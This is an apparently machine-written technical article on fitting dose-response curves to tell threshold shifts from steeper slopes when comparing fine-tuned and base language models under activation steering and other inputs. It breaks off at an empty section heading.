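# Distinguishing threshold shifts from steeper response curves when comparing fine-tuned and base AI models

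## What a response curve can show about fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model that has already gone through a first, much larger round of training. It can involve imitating examples, learning from people's preferences or reinforcement learning. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, refuse some requests or get better at a particular job. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the fine-tuned model is the same model afterwards. Usually the base model has only learned to predict text, but some studies start from a model that already follows instructions.

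Fine-tuned models often show some behaviour, such as flattering the user or solving a certain type of problem, more frequently than their base models do. That difference alone doesn't show what fine-tuning changed. It may have lowered the threshold, so that a weaker trigger now produces the behaviour. Or the threshold may be the same, but once the behaviour starts, it increases more steeply as the trigger gets stronger, or reaches a higher maximum rate. To find out, an experimenter has to vary the strength of the trigger (the dose) and record how often each model shows the behaviour at each dose. The plot of behaviour against dose is the response curve. Few published experiments fit complete curves to both a base model and its fine-tuned version, so much of the available evidence addresses the question only indirectly.

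A dose can be the number of worked examples in the prompt, or the strength of a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations (the lists of numbers that each layer computes on the way to the next word). Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, describes the usual method, in which researchers subtract the activations that go with a trait's absence from those that go with its presence, then add a multiple of the resulting direction while the model writes. That multiple, the steering coefficient, is the dose, and a dose of zero leaves the model unaltered. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) uses "dose response" the same way for a related kind of internal intervention, with negative doses pushing in the opposite direction.

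The size of a steering coefficient means little by itself. In a study of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested coefficients up to 5,000 in Google's Gemma but only up to 500 in Alibaba's Qwen, because Qwen's activations are smaller at the layer used. Steering too hard also breaks the model, which puts a practical limit on the dose.

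### The four-parameter curve

Many response curves look like a stretched S: flat at low doses, rising in the middle, flat again at the top. The standard formula for such a curve is the four-parameter logistic:

p(x) = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the dose and p(x) is the rate of the behaviour. The floor and ceiling are the rates that the curve approaches at very low and very high doses. The threshold, m, is the dose at which the response is halfway between floor and ceiling, because when x = m the exponential equals 1 and the fraction equals half the distance from floor to ceiling. The slope, s, sets how fast the response rises around the threshold.

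The threshold is the dose at which performance is halfway between floor and ceiling, which need not be 50% correct. *The psychometric function I* (Wichmann and Hill, 2000) discusses perception experiments in which an observer picks one of two options and so gets half the answers right by guessing. With a floor of 50% and a ceiling near 100%, the threshold falls at roughly 75% correct. A language model with a floor of zero and a ceiling of 40% never reaches 50% at any dose, and its threshold is the dose that gives 20%.

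If fine-tuning changes one parameter and leaves the other three alone, the two curves differ in a recognisable way:

| Change after fine-tuning | Well below the old threshold | At the old threshold | Well above the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Small increase | Large increase | Small increase, same ceiling |
| Steeper slope | Small decrease, same floor | No change | Small increase, same ceiling |
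| Higher ceiling | Almost no change | Increase by half the rise in the ceiling | Increase by nearly the whole rise |
| Higher floor | Increase by nearly the whole rise in the floor | Increase by half the rise | Almost no change |

A threshold shift, in the strict sense, is the change in the top row, where the whole curve moves sideways but its slope, floor and ceiling stay the same.

"A stronger response once triggered" could mean a steeper slope or a higher ceiling, since both make the plotted line climb faster. At the threshold, the curve rises by s × (ceiling − floor) / 4 per unit of dose. Suppose a base model has a threshold of 4, a slope of 1, a floor of zero and a ceiling of 50%. At dose 4, its curve climbs by 12.5 percentage points per unit. Doubling the slope raises this to 25 points, and so does doubling the ceiling to 100%. But at dose 3, where the base model responds 13% of the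 time, the model with the doubled slope responds 6% of the time and the model with the doubled ceiling 27%. At very high doses, the model with the doubled slope still levels off at 50%. The steepness of the plotted line therefore does not reliably indicate s, and "slope" from here on means only the parameter s.

A single error in the data can also make a lower ceiling look like a shallower slope. Wichmann and Hill give an example in which an observer answers perfectly in the last block of trials, at the strongest stimulus, until a blink on the fiftieth trial leads to a wrong guess. If the fit holds the ceiling at 100%, that error cuts the estimated slope from 1.045 to 0.560, because the formula can only account for an error at a strong stimulus by flattening the whole curve. If the fit can lower the ceiling slightly, the estimate hardly changes (1.062). A language model that occasionally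 produces garbled output at a high dose can cause the same problem, and a comparison that assumes a ceiling of 100% for both models could then report a small difference in ceiling as a difference in slope.

### Two fine-tuned models that look alike at one dose

Now let the floor be 0 and the ceiling 1 throughout, so that only threshold and slope can differ. The base model has m = 4 and s = 1. Model A is a fine-tuned version with a lower threshold, m = 3, and the same slope. Model B is another fine-tuned version, with the original threshold of 4 and a doubled slope, s = 2. The formula gives these response rates:

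| Dose | Base model | Model A (threshold 3, slope 1) | Model B (threshold 4, slope 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| 4 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 88% | 88% |
| 6 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

An evaluator who tests only at dose 5 finds that the behaviour rose from 73% to 88% in both fine-tuned models and can't tell them apart. More trials at dose 5 would only make the 88% estimate more precise.

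A measurement at one dose can't determine both the threshold m and the slope s, because it gives one equation with two unknowns. The log-odds of a rate p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). When the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1, the log-odds of the response is s(x − m), a straight line in the dose x. A rate of 88% corresponds to log-odds of 2, so the measurement at dose 5 establishes only that s(5 − m) = 2. Model A satisfies this with a slope of 1 and a threshold of 3, and model B with a slope of 2 and a threshold of 4. A model with a slope of 4 and a threshold of 4.5 would satisfy it too.

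Dose 3 supplies the second equation. Model A responds 50% of the time there, up from the base model's 27%, while model B responds 12% of the time, which is less than the base model. Between doses 3 and 5 the log-odds rise by 2 in model A and by 4 in model B, so the slopes are 1 and 2, and the thresholds follow. An evaluator who had tested only at dose 3 would have reported that fine-tuning made the behaviour more common in A and suppressed it in B. (Pinto found reversals of this kind in real steering data, though by comparing the same models in chat and in agent settings rather than before and after fine-tuning.)

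Two doses are enough here because the example fixes the floor and ceiling in advance. When all four parameters are unknown, two response rates cannot determine them, so the experimenter needs readings near the bottom and top of the curve as well as in the middle.

### The intercept is not the threshold

Most statistical software fits this kind of curve as a logistic regression, which writes the log-odds as an intercept plus a coefficient times the dose x. The coefficient is the slope s. The intercept depends on both the slope and the threshold m, because s(x − m) expands to −sm + sx, which makes the intercept −sm. The threshold is therefore minus the intercept divided by the slope.

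The intercept is −4 for the base model, −3 for model A and −8 for model B. It measures the log-odds of the behaviour at dose zero. With no push, the base model shows the behaviour about 1.8% of the time, A 4.7% and B 0.03%. These rates can be worth knowing, but they don't show whether the threshold moved. B's intercept moved furthest, although its threshold did not move at all, so someone who compared intercepts would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had made B much harder to trigger and had barely affected A.

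The same gap appears in *Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026), which works through a logistic dose-response curve with an intercept of −3 and a slope of 0.8. The curve's halfway dose is 3 divided by 0.8, or 3.75, but the paper calculates the dose at which the risk of harm reaches 10%, which is 1.004. Either dose could be called "the threshold" in ordinary speech, and the choice affects comparisons between models. In the example above, the 10% dose is 1.8 for the base model, 0.8 for A and 2.9 for B. B's threshold has therefore risen by the 10% standard, but by the halfway standard used here it is unchanged and the curve is steeper. The two standards disagree because a threshold set at a response level below half depends partly on the slope.

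Fine-tuning can also change the threshold and slope together. Suppose it makes the model act as if every dose were twice as large, which is called an input gain of 2. The base model's log-odds then change from −4 + x to −4 + 2x, which halves the threshold to 2, doubles the slope to 2 and leaves the intercept unchanged. On a logarithmic dose axis, the same gain shifts the curve sideways without changing its steepness, as *A single unified model for fitting simple to complex receptor response data* explains for drug receptors. Whether a change counts as a threshold shift therefore depends partly on the axis.

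### Curves of other shapes

A language model's response may not follow an S-shaped curve. When *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 along five moral dimensions, the responses were close to straight lines over the range of doses, and a single gradient summarised each one well. A straight stretch shows neither floor nor ceiling. Shifting the line left looks the same as raising it, so an experimenter can't tell whether the threshold fell or the floor rose. If the line gets steeper, the experimenter also can't tell whether s or the ceiling increased. Such data can show that two models differ in sensitivity over the tested range, but separating the four parameters requires a wider range.

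Other response curves change direction as the dose increases. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered one model along five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with the dose until the output abruptly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, intermediate doses made performance worse, and high doses pushed the model into a new, stable pattern. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration only weakened the model's dominant behaviour, which was to ask the user, without replacing it with another action. A logistic curve can describe the autonomy data if the fit stops before the collapse, but a single threshold cannot describe the tool-use data.

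### Where the vocabulary comes from

The curve goes back to Archibald Hill's 1910 work on how oxygen binds to haemoglobin (*Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research*). Pharmacologists describe a drug by its potency, usually measured as the concentration that gives half of the maximum response (the EC50), and its efficacy, the size of that maximum. People often confuse the two, according to *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice*, a primer for eye doctors. A drug that reaches its half-maximum at a lower concentration than another can still have a smaller effect at high concentrations. In these terms, a threshold shift is a change in potency and a higher ceiling is a change in efficacy. Steepness is described separately, by the Hill coefficient. The terms "threshold" and "slope" come from psychophysics,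 the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Its psychometric curve plots the frequency of a response against the strength of a stimulus and typically has an S shape (Zhang, 2025, *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*).

Terms borrowed from other fields can mislead. Pharmacologists also use "efficacy" in a stricter sense, which the Pharmacology Education Project's *Glossary terms* defines as the difference in response between drugs that occupy the same number of receptors. That definition doesn't apply to language models, which have no receptors. Potency doesn't identify a mechanism even in pharmacology. It depends on both how tightly a drug binds and what the drug does once bound, according to the *potency* entry in the international chemistry union IUPAC's dictionary of terms, so two equally potent drugs can differ in both respects. Likewise, a threshold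 shift in a fine-tuned model describes a change in the curve but doesn't identify its cause. "Slope" sometimes means the inverse of steepness. In the formula that Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) use for psychometric curves in *ALINE*, the parameter called "slope" divides the distance from the threshold, so a smaller value makes a steeper curve.

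## Choosing the input and putting both models on one scale

An experimenter has to decide what goes on the horizontal axis before comparing two response curves. Fine-tuning can change both how a model encodes a prompt and how it then produces a response, and different inputs test different parts of that process. Even with the right input, changing the units or the axis can make a threshold shift appear as a steeper slope.

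### Four inputs and what they can reveal

A steering vector enters partway through the network, after the earlier layers have processed the prompt. Its coefficient can be positive or negative, so a sweep can measure the curve above and below the unsteered rate. But steering bypasses most of the model's processing of the prompt. Suppose the only effect of fine-tuning was that the model detected subtler signs that a user wants to be flattered. A steering sweep would show the fine-tuned model further along the curve at a coefficient of zero, but it couldn't identify the cues responsible. Strong steering can also produce internal states that no prompt would produce, in which case we may learn little about ordinary use from the response.

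Worked examples in the prompt are closer to how people use models, and both models receive the same text. But an example can trigger a behaviour the model already has, teach it something new, show what an answer should look like, or do several of these at once. A base model trained only to predict text may need one or two examples before it answers the question at all, while an instruction-tuned model needs none. The base model's threshold would then be higher for a reason unrelated to the behaviour under study.

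Graded wording is closer still to real use. The experimenter might make a user's opinion increasingly obvious, or include more of a phrase that triggers the behaviour. These doses have a known order, but we can't tell whether the step from a faint hint to a clear hint is as large as the step from a clear hint to an outright statement, so the slope s has no fixed meaning. The floor, the ceiling and the order of the two curves at each dose still don't depend on the spacing. If the curves cross, no respacing of the doses can turn the difference into a pure threshold shift, because shifting a rising curve sideways puts it entirely above or below the original.

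The number of attempts differs from other doses because the input stays the same. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs about 69 attempts to reach a 50% chance, and one that succeeds 4% of the time needs about 17. On a logarithmic axis, the two curves have the same shape and are about a factor of four apart. For a single prompt, a sweep over attempts can therefore show only a sideways shift, not a steeper response, whatever fine-tuning did. It is still useful for finding rare successes that one attempt would miss.

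Steering is the best of the four options for separating a threshold shift from a change in slope, but it requires access to the model's activations. A sweep over examples is a reasonable substitute without that access, and is also a useful check on steering results.

### When fine-tuning multiplies the dose

The earlier example of an input gain of 2 extends to any gain g. The base model's log-odds s(x − m) become

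s(gx − m) = sg(x − m/g)

so the new slope is sg and the new threshold is m/g. Someone who fits logistic curves to both models will report two changes when fine-tuning made only one.

The Hill curve is 1 / (1 + (m/x)^h), where h is the Hill coefficient. Replacing x with gx gives 1 / (1 + ((m/g)/x)^h), so the threshold again falls to m/g, but h stays the same. Belgacem (2025) shows why in *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions*, a paper on gene networks. The Hill curve is a logistic curve with h ln(x/m) as its input, so it responds to equal multiplications of the dose, while an ordinary logistic curve responds to equal additions. Multiplying x by g adds ln g to ln x, which moves the Hill curve sideways on a logarithmic axis.

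The table compares the two formulas for a threshold of 4. A logistic slope of 1 and a Hill coefficient of 4 make the base curves equally steep at that dose.

| Dose | Logistic, base | Logistic, gain 2 | Hill, base | Hill, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 12% | 0.4% | 6% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 98% | 50% | 94% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.9% | 94% | 99.6% |

Under both formulas, the gain-2 column is the base column moved up one row, because a dose of 2 now has the effect that a dose of 4 had before. A gain therefore shifts any curve sideways on a logarithmic axis. The Hill formula has the advantage that its steepness parameter stays constant under this shift. The log-odds gap between the models is 2.8 at every dose for the Hill curves, but for the logistic curves it equals the dose, so it grows from 1 to 8.

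Belgacem (2026), in *Logistic Gene Regulatory Networks*, points out that a Hill curve's slope at its threshold m, measured on a linear axis, is h/(4m), so it depends on the threshold as well as on h. In the example, the slope doubles from 25 to 50 percentage points per unit of dose. An experimenter who mixed the two descriptions, by fitting Hill curves but judging steepness from a linear plot, would report a steeper response even though h hadn't changed.

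Suppose fine-tuning adds an offset, so the model acts as if a fixed amount c of the input were always present. Its log-odds are then s(x + c − m). On a linear axis this is a pure threshold shift, from m to m − c. On a logarithmic axis the curve changes shape, because adding one unit doubles a dose of 1 but raises a dose of 100 by only 1%.

Comparing the models at dose zero helps distinguish a gain from an offset. Twice zero is zero, so a gain of 2 leaves the base model's rate of 1.8% unchanged, while an offset of 1 raises it to 4.7%. Fine-tuning can do both. A model with the original threshold of 4 and a doubled slope has log-odds of 2x − 8, which equals 2(x − 2) − 4, a gain of 2 combined with an offset of −2. In these terms, steepening the curve without moving its threshold takes both changes, which cancel at dose 4.

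### Choosing the axis before seeing the data

If two curves rise steadily from the same floor to the same ceiling and never cross, the dose axis can be stretched so that they differ only by a sideways shift. When the fine-tuned curve is the higher one, an experimenter can start at any dose and find the larger dose at which the base model matches the fine-tuned model's response. Repeating this in both directions gives a sequence of doses, which the experimenter places at equal intervals on the new axis. The experimenter can space the doses within one interval freely, and the matching then fixes the spacing in the others. Someone who picks the axis after seeing both curves can therefore produce a threshold shift almost whenever they want one.

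It is safer to consider how the dose acts before choosing an axis. A linear axis suits a steering coefficient, which acts additively on the activations and can be negative. For the number of examples, a logarithmic axis is a sensible default because going from one to two probably matters more than going from 101 to 102, though that is a guess about the task. For the number of attempts, the formula itself is a reason to use a logarithmic axis. Graded wordings can only be ranked.

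A pilot run can test the choice of axis. The experimenter runs only the base model on a separate set of prompts, fits the logistic curve on both a linear and a logarithmic axis, and records the choice before running the fine-tuned model. The base curve alone can't reveal which axis would make the comparison look like a shift, so the pilot can't favour that result. The pilot may not settle the choice, because both forms can often fit the same dose-response data, as Belgacem notes. In that case the experimenter should keep the axis they had already chosen by reasoning and report the results on the other as a check. If the slopes match on only one of the two axes, "an apparent gain" or "an apparent offset" is a more accurate description than "a threshold shift".

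A logarithmic axis cannot show a dose of zero. Plotting log(1 + x) would include it, but a gain of 2 would then move the curve by 0.41 near a dose of 1 and by 0.69 near a dose of 100, so it would no longer be a pure shift. It is better to fit the Hill formula to the dose itself. At x = 0, the formula with a floor returns that floor, so the zero-dose trials stay in the fit and help to estimate it. The floor has to be free to vary, because the plain Hill curve forces the response at dose zero to be zero. Belgacem objects to this in genetics because genes are never completely silent, and language models also often show a behaviour at dose zero.

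When the input is the number of examples, zero may differ in kind from one, because the first example also shows the format. If the rate jumps between zero and one by far more than the rest of the curve would predict, the experimenter can fit the curve from one example upwards and report the zero-example rate separately. In a steering sweep, zero is an ordinary point on a linear axis, and negative coefficients can push the rate below its value at zero.

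### Why an internal offset is a threshold shift

Steering gives a particularly clear case of an offset. Let h be the base model's activations at some layer for a given prompt, and let v be the steering vector. Steering at dose x replaces h with h + xv. Now suppose that fine-tuning added a constant amount of the same direction, so that the fine-tuned model's activations are h + cv before any steering. At dose x they become

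h + cv + xv = h + (x + c)v

The later layers receive the same input as they would in the base model at dose x + c. If fine-tuning did not change those layers, the fine-tuned model's response at x equals the base model's response at x + c. The fine-tuned model's threshold is then m − c, and its slope, floor and ceiling are unchanged. With c = 1, the threshold falls from 4 to 3.

The argument holds for any curve shape, but only if c is the same for every prompt. If c varies, each prompt's curve moves by a different amount, and the averaged curve can change steepness. Fine-tuning will usually also move activations in directions other than v, and the algebra doesn't cover what those changes do.

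### What theory predicts for the steering curve

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the shape of the curve for a simplified language model in which every word belongs to exactly one concept, training has perfectly reproduced the probabilities in the data, and a single linear step turns the activations into word probabilities. The steering vector is the usual difference between activations.

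Each word has a score M, which measures on a logarithmic scale how much more likely the word is after texts that show the concept than after texts that don't. Steering at dose x multiplies each word's probability by exp(xM), then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. The total probability of the concept's words rises steadily with the dose. At any dose, the log-odds of this total increase at a rate equal to the average score of the concept's words minus the average score of all other words.

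If that gap is constant, the curve is exactly logistic and the gap is its slope. Suppose every word in the concept scores 2 and every other word scores −1, so the slope is 3. If the concept starts at 1%, its log-odds start at −4.6 and the threshold is 4.6/3, or about 1.5. If fine-tuning raised the starting rate to 5% and left the scores alone, the threshold would fall to about 1.0 and the slope would still be 3. The slope would change if fine-tuning changed the gap between the scores.

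Real scores vary from word to word. As the dose rises, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring words in each group, so both groups' average scores rise and the gap between them can change. When the gap changes, the curve is S-shaped but not exactly logistic. The probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls as a few other words become more likely. An experimenter who tracks the behaviour through one word's probability may therefore see that probability fall while the behaviour as a whole is still increasing.

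Full-sized networks add another complication because their layers rescale their inputs to a standard size. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the steering coefficient grows, the output approaches a distribution set by the steering vector and the final layer, regardless of the prompt. The ceiling of a steering curve may therefore reflect the vector more than how the model would respond to any particular user. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Their error grew roughly with the square of the coefficient near zero and levelled off at larger values.

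The authors tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network to one with eight billion parameters. They steered towards 12 concepts, sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength, and had another language model judge whether the concept was present. The curves were "mostly sigmoidal", but less regular when steering acted on early layers, for harder concepts such as lying, and in Meta's Llama 2. The study supports using a sigmoid curve. It included base and instruction-tuned models but didn't compare response curves before and after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show whether or how fine-tuning changes the curve.

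One of the irregular curves came from a judging error. Steering Google's Gemma 3 1B towards "evil" produced a measured rate that rose early, dipped and rose again. The judge had counted outputs containing words like "cold" or "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of the early spike. If fine-tuning made a model more inclined to use such words, the same error could make its threshold look lower.

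### How well fitted curves match

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured steering by the log-odds of an answer that showed the target trait against one that didn't, with both answers fixed for each question. This separates the model's preference from its ability to write coherent text, which they measured by the total probability of the two answers. In Google's Gemma 2 9B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, both instruction-tuned, the preference log-odds rose in a nearly straight line at small steering coefficients, then bent, then flattened.

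The fitted formula is (αx + β)D(x) + b, where α, β and b are constants and D(x) is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as steering pushes the activations away from the states the later layers were trained to handle. While D stays near 1, the formula is a straight line in log-odds, which is the ordinary logistic curve. When D starts to fall, the line bends, which would appear in a four-parameter fit as a ceiling below 100%.

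The fits were close. R², the share of the variation the curve explains, was above 0.95 in most settings, with a low of 0.83 in the main results. It fell to 0.70 in one setting when Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to the test questions. But the formula has nine adjustable constants, three of them for each sign of the coefficient, so it can fit many smooth curves. The results are good evidence that log-odds are roughly linear at small doses, but weaker evidence for the proposed explanation of the bend. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether base and fine-tuned models share the same constants.

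The two papers together support a linear axis for steering and a logistic curve over moderate doses. They also show that the model starts to break down at the high doses the experimenter needs to estimate the ceiling. This makes a difference in ceilings harder to trust than a difference in thresholds.

### Which direction to add

Each source of the steering vector biases the comparison differently. A vector from the base model may fit the fine-tuned model poorly if fine-tuning has rotated the model's direction for the behaviour. Suppose the two models' directions are 60 degrees apart and only the component of the vector along a model's own direction affects its behaviour. The base vector then has half its usual effect in the fine-tuned model, a gain of 0.5. A threshold of 4 becomes 8 and a slope of 1 becomes 0.5, even if both models are equally sensitive to their own directions. A vector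 from the fine-tuned model causes the opposite bias.

Using each model's own vector avoids the mismatch, but the coefficients then no longer share a unit because they scale different vectors. Scaling the two vectors to equal length and averaging them treats the models evenly, but the result may not work well in either. Running both vectors in both models is the most informative design and gives four curves. If the threshold falls by a similar amount with either vector, the choice of direction probably didn't cause the drop.

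The two models' vectors should also be built from the same fixed set of texts. In one set-up, Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared texts about the concept with text that the model under study generated from an empty prompt. A base model and its fine-tuned version would generate different text from that prompt, so their vectors could differ even if both models represented the concept identically. In the simplified theory, the choice of comparison texts also changes the scores of words outside the concept, which changes the slope.

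A difference between two vectors isn't by itself evidence that fine-tuning changed the representation. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt in a single chat model, Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well overall. Braun also found that steering was more reliable when the examples used to build a vector gave similar directions. Measuring that similarity in both models before the sweep would be worthwhile, because a direction that is well defined in one model and vague in the other could produce a spurious gain.

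### Units for the steering coefficient

A coefficient's meaning depends on both the vector's length and the size of the activations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues looked at the most probable words at a coefficient of 200 with their original vectors and at 2,000 with vectors rescaled to a standard length. A comparison could reasonably use any of three units, and switching between them can create or remove a gain.

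The simplest option is to use raw units, adding the same vector, multiplied by the same number, to both models. This works well if their activations are of similar size at that layer. If fine-tuning made the activations 25% larger, an added vector 10% as large as the base model's activations is only 8% as large as the fine-tuned model's. This relative size may matter more than the raw size, because later layers rescale what they receive. Two models with identical curves in relative units would then differ in raw units, with the fine-tuned model's threshold 25% higher and its slope 20% lower.

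Dividing the push by the typical size, or norm, of each model's activations corrects for this. But it can overcorrect, since the activations may have grown in directions unrelated to the behaviour.

The third unit is the behavioural gap, the distance between a model's average activations when the behaviour is present and when it is absent. A dose of 1 then moves the model from one average to the other. This unit is easy to interpret, but fine-tuning may have changed the gap. Suppose two models respond identically to raw pushes, each with a threshold of 4, and the gap is 1 in the base model and 2 in the fine-tuned model. In gap units, the fine-tuned model's threshold is 2 and its slope is twice the base model's. The two models differ in these units because fine-tuning moved the two averages further apart, not because the later layers respond differently to a given push.

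Raw units with a shared vector are probably the best choice for the main analysis, with norm-relative units as a check. On a linear axis, changing the unit changes the threshold and the slope but not their product, so the log-odds at dose zero stay the same. On a logarithmic axis, it only shifts the curve sideways, so it can affect a comparison of thresholds but not of Hill coefficients. The floor and ceiling don't depend on the unit on either axis.

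A last check is whether the dose carries through to later layers equally in both models. The experimenter runs each model with and without a small dose, subtracts one set of activations from the other at several later layers, and measures how much of the difference lies along the behaviour's direction there. If the fine-tuned model shows 1.5 times as much as the base model, it has in effect received a larger dose by that point. Dividing by 1.5 corrects for this, but whether to do so depends on the question. If fine-tuning made the later layers amplify the signal, the correction would remove the change the experiment was meant to find, so the experimenter should report the uncorrected curves as well.

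## Running the sweep over input strengths

The experimenter can begin the sweep after choosing the axis, the vector and the unit. Most of the work is selecting doses that cover the rising part of both curves and ruling out other reasons the measured rate might change.

### From the pilot to the full sweep

Both models have to get the same prompts, word for word. If the base model needs a question-and-answer frame to respond, the fine-tuned model should get the same frame. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the frame.

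After recording the choice of axis, the experimenter runs a pilot with a few widely spaced doses, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, on prompts that the main sweep won't use. Both models need a pilot because a range that suits the base model may miss the fine-tuned model's threshold. The pilot also shows whether there is enough change to measure. In his study of steering in chat and agent settings, Pinto kept a model only if steering changed its response in chat by at least 25 percentage points, so a behaviour that starts at 20% couldn't meet his criterion by decreasing, whatever the dose.

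Pinto's rule is a sensible minimum for the main sweep. Each curve needs at least five doses, with the largest at least four times the smallest and some on either side of the threshold. Of 25 pairs of sweeps from his earlier work, only one met this rule. One of the failures shows why the number of doses isn't enough by itself. The response rate was 72% at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32, so the drop happened between 4 and 8, where he had no measurements. Another dose above 8 would not have helped locate the threshold.

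The spacing between doses also limits how steep a slope the sweep can measure. Suppose the doses are one unit apart and the fine-tuned model's threshold is 4. With a slope of 4, it responds 1.8% of the time at dose 3 and 98.2% at dose 5. With a slope of 8, the rates are 0.03% and 99.97%. At 200 prompts per dose, that is a difference of three or four responses at each end, which a few scoring errors would hide. If the response rate in the pilot goes from near 0% to near 100% between neighbouring doses, the main sweep needs extra doses between them. Both models should be tested at every dose, so that the two fits cover the same range.

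A large push in any direction disturbs a network. To measure this effect, the experimenter repeats the sweep with random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Pinto used at least five random vectors per condition. Testing the steering vector and five random vectors at five doses on 200 prompts takes 6,000 responses per model.

Random vectors control for little besides the size of the vector added to the activations. Llama 3.1 8B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction the network uses. A random vector may therefore do nothing even when any meaningful vector would have changed the behaviour, so vectors for unrelated concepts, such as trumpets or betrayal, are a stricter control.

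Subtracting the random-direction response before fitting can change the result. Pinto fitted the uncorrected responses and tried the subtraction as a check, and it changed the sign or status of the threshold difference in three of eight conditions. Plotting the random curves beside the real ones lets readers judge for themselves.

The sweep also needs a dose of zero, with everything else unchanged. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and counted how often they broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. This never happened in 7,892 trials without steering, which is good evidence that steering caused the restarts. A fine-tuned model needs its own zero-dose run, because training can make a behaviour appear even at a dose of zero.

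### Scoring coherence separately

Strong steering eventually turns the output into repetition or nonsense, and an automatic scorer may still detect the behaviour in it. The blog post *Same recipe, different curves* describes steering Mistral 7B towards formal language. At one layer, the measured effect was 15.6, far larger than any other, but the text was degenerate and repetitive. The author caught this because each effect had a coherence measure beside it, based on repetition and on how low a probability the unsteered model assigned to the text.

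Models also break down at different doses. In the same post, the formality effect in Qwen 2.5 7B peaked at a dose of about 4–5.5% of the size of the activations, then reversed as the text became incoherent. In Llama 3.1 8B, it kept rising up to the last coherent dose, at about 20%. At 28%, Qwen scored zero on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, while Llama scored 36% and 37%. These results come from one vector per model and concept, so they are examples rather than estimates. But if fine-tuning changes how well a model tolerates high doses, the top of its response curve will change even if its tendency towards the behaviour hasn't.

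How the experimenter counts incoherent outputs also affects the curve. Suppose that at a high dose 100 of 200 outputs are coherent, and 90 of those show the behaviour. The rate is 90% if the experimenter drops the incoherent outputs and 45% if they count as failures. Dropping them also leaves a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set of prompts. In the conditions Pinto accepted, the smallest set at any dose was 26 outputs out of about 200. It is best to show both rates and a separate curve for coherence. If the threshold lies well below the dose at which half the outputs become incoherent, incoherence probably didn't create it.

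A flat curve also needs checking. The Mistral formality vector barely moved the model in either direction, which looked like resistance to steering. But when the author rebuilt the vector from different subsets of the examples, the versions pointed in inconsistent and sometimes opposite directions. Their cosines, which run from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. The same model's sentiment vector, built from the same fraction of examples, had a cosine of 0.95 and steered normally. Without this check, an experimenter who got a flat curve from a fine-tuned model's vector could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had removed the behaviour.

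### Letting the responses choose the doses

A fixed grid wastes trials if most doses land on the flat parts of the curve. An adaptive method uses the responses so far to choose the next dose. McKenzie and colleagues needed an adaptive method because they steered along many features that required very different doses. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features. When they gave every feature the same dose, restarts in Llama 3.3 70B peaked at 2.7% of responses, compared with 7.4% when they calibrated the dose for each feature.

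They used probabilistic bisection, a search method that allows for noisy responses. It assigns a probability to each possible target dose, tests the median of that distribution, then shifts probability towards the side where the response suggests the target lies. Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8, so the first test is at 4. The response suggests that 4 is too weak, and the experimenter expects such a result to be right 70% of the time. The method then puts 70% of the probability above 4 and 30% below, which moves the median to about 5.1, the next dose to test. Ordinary bisection would have ruled out everything below 4, so one misleading response could have permanently excluded the target.

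Bisection concentrates trials around the threshold, where they carry almost no information about slope. At the threshold, s(x − m) is zero for any slope s, so a shallow curve and a steep one predict the same response. With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, the most informative doses for slope are those that give rates of about 8% and 92%. For a threshold of 4 and a slope of 1, these doses are 1.6 and 6.4. A trial half a unit from the threshold carries less than a seventh as much information about slope as a trial at either of those doses. Bisection also avoids the extremes of the curve, which the fit needs to estimate the floor and ceiling.

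A reasonable compromise is to find each model's threshold by bisection on a separate set of prompts, then run a fixed grid of input strengths around both thresholds. McKenzie and colleagues did something similar in Llama 3.3 70B, testing ten doses from well below to well above the typical calibrated dose, with about 226 responses at each.

They define the threshold as the dose at which a judge model scores the first answer 30 out of 100 on average. Unsteered answers scored about 90 and badly derailed ones close to zero, so the dose that produces half the drop would give a score nearer 45. The threshold can therefore change even when only the slope of the curve does.

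In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction and recalibrated the steering strengths for each fine-tuned version. More of this training data produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed flat. Recalibration suited their question because it made the first answers about equally bad in every version. But it also cancels any difference in how much steering it takes to derail each version. To measure that difference, an experimenter would have to compare the calibrated strengths.

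### Pinto's sweep in chat and agent settings

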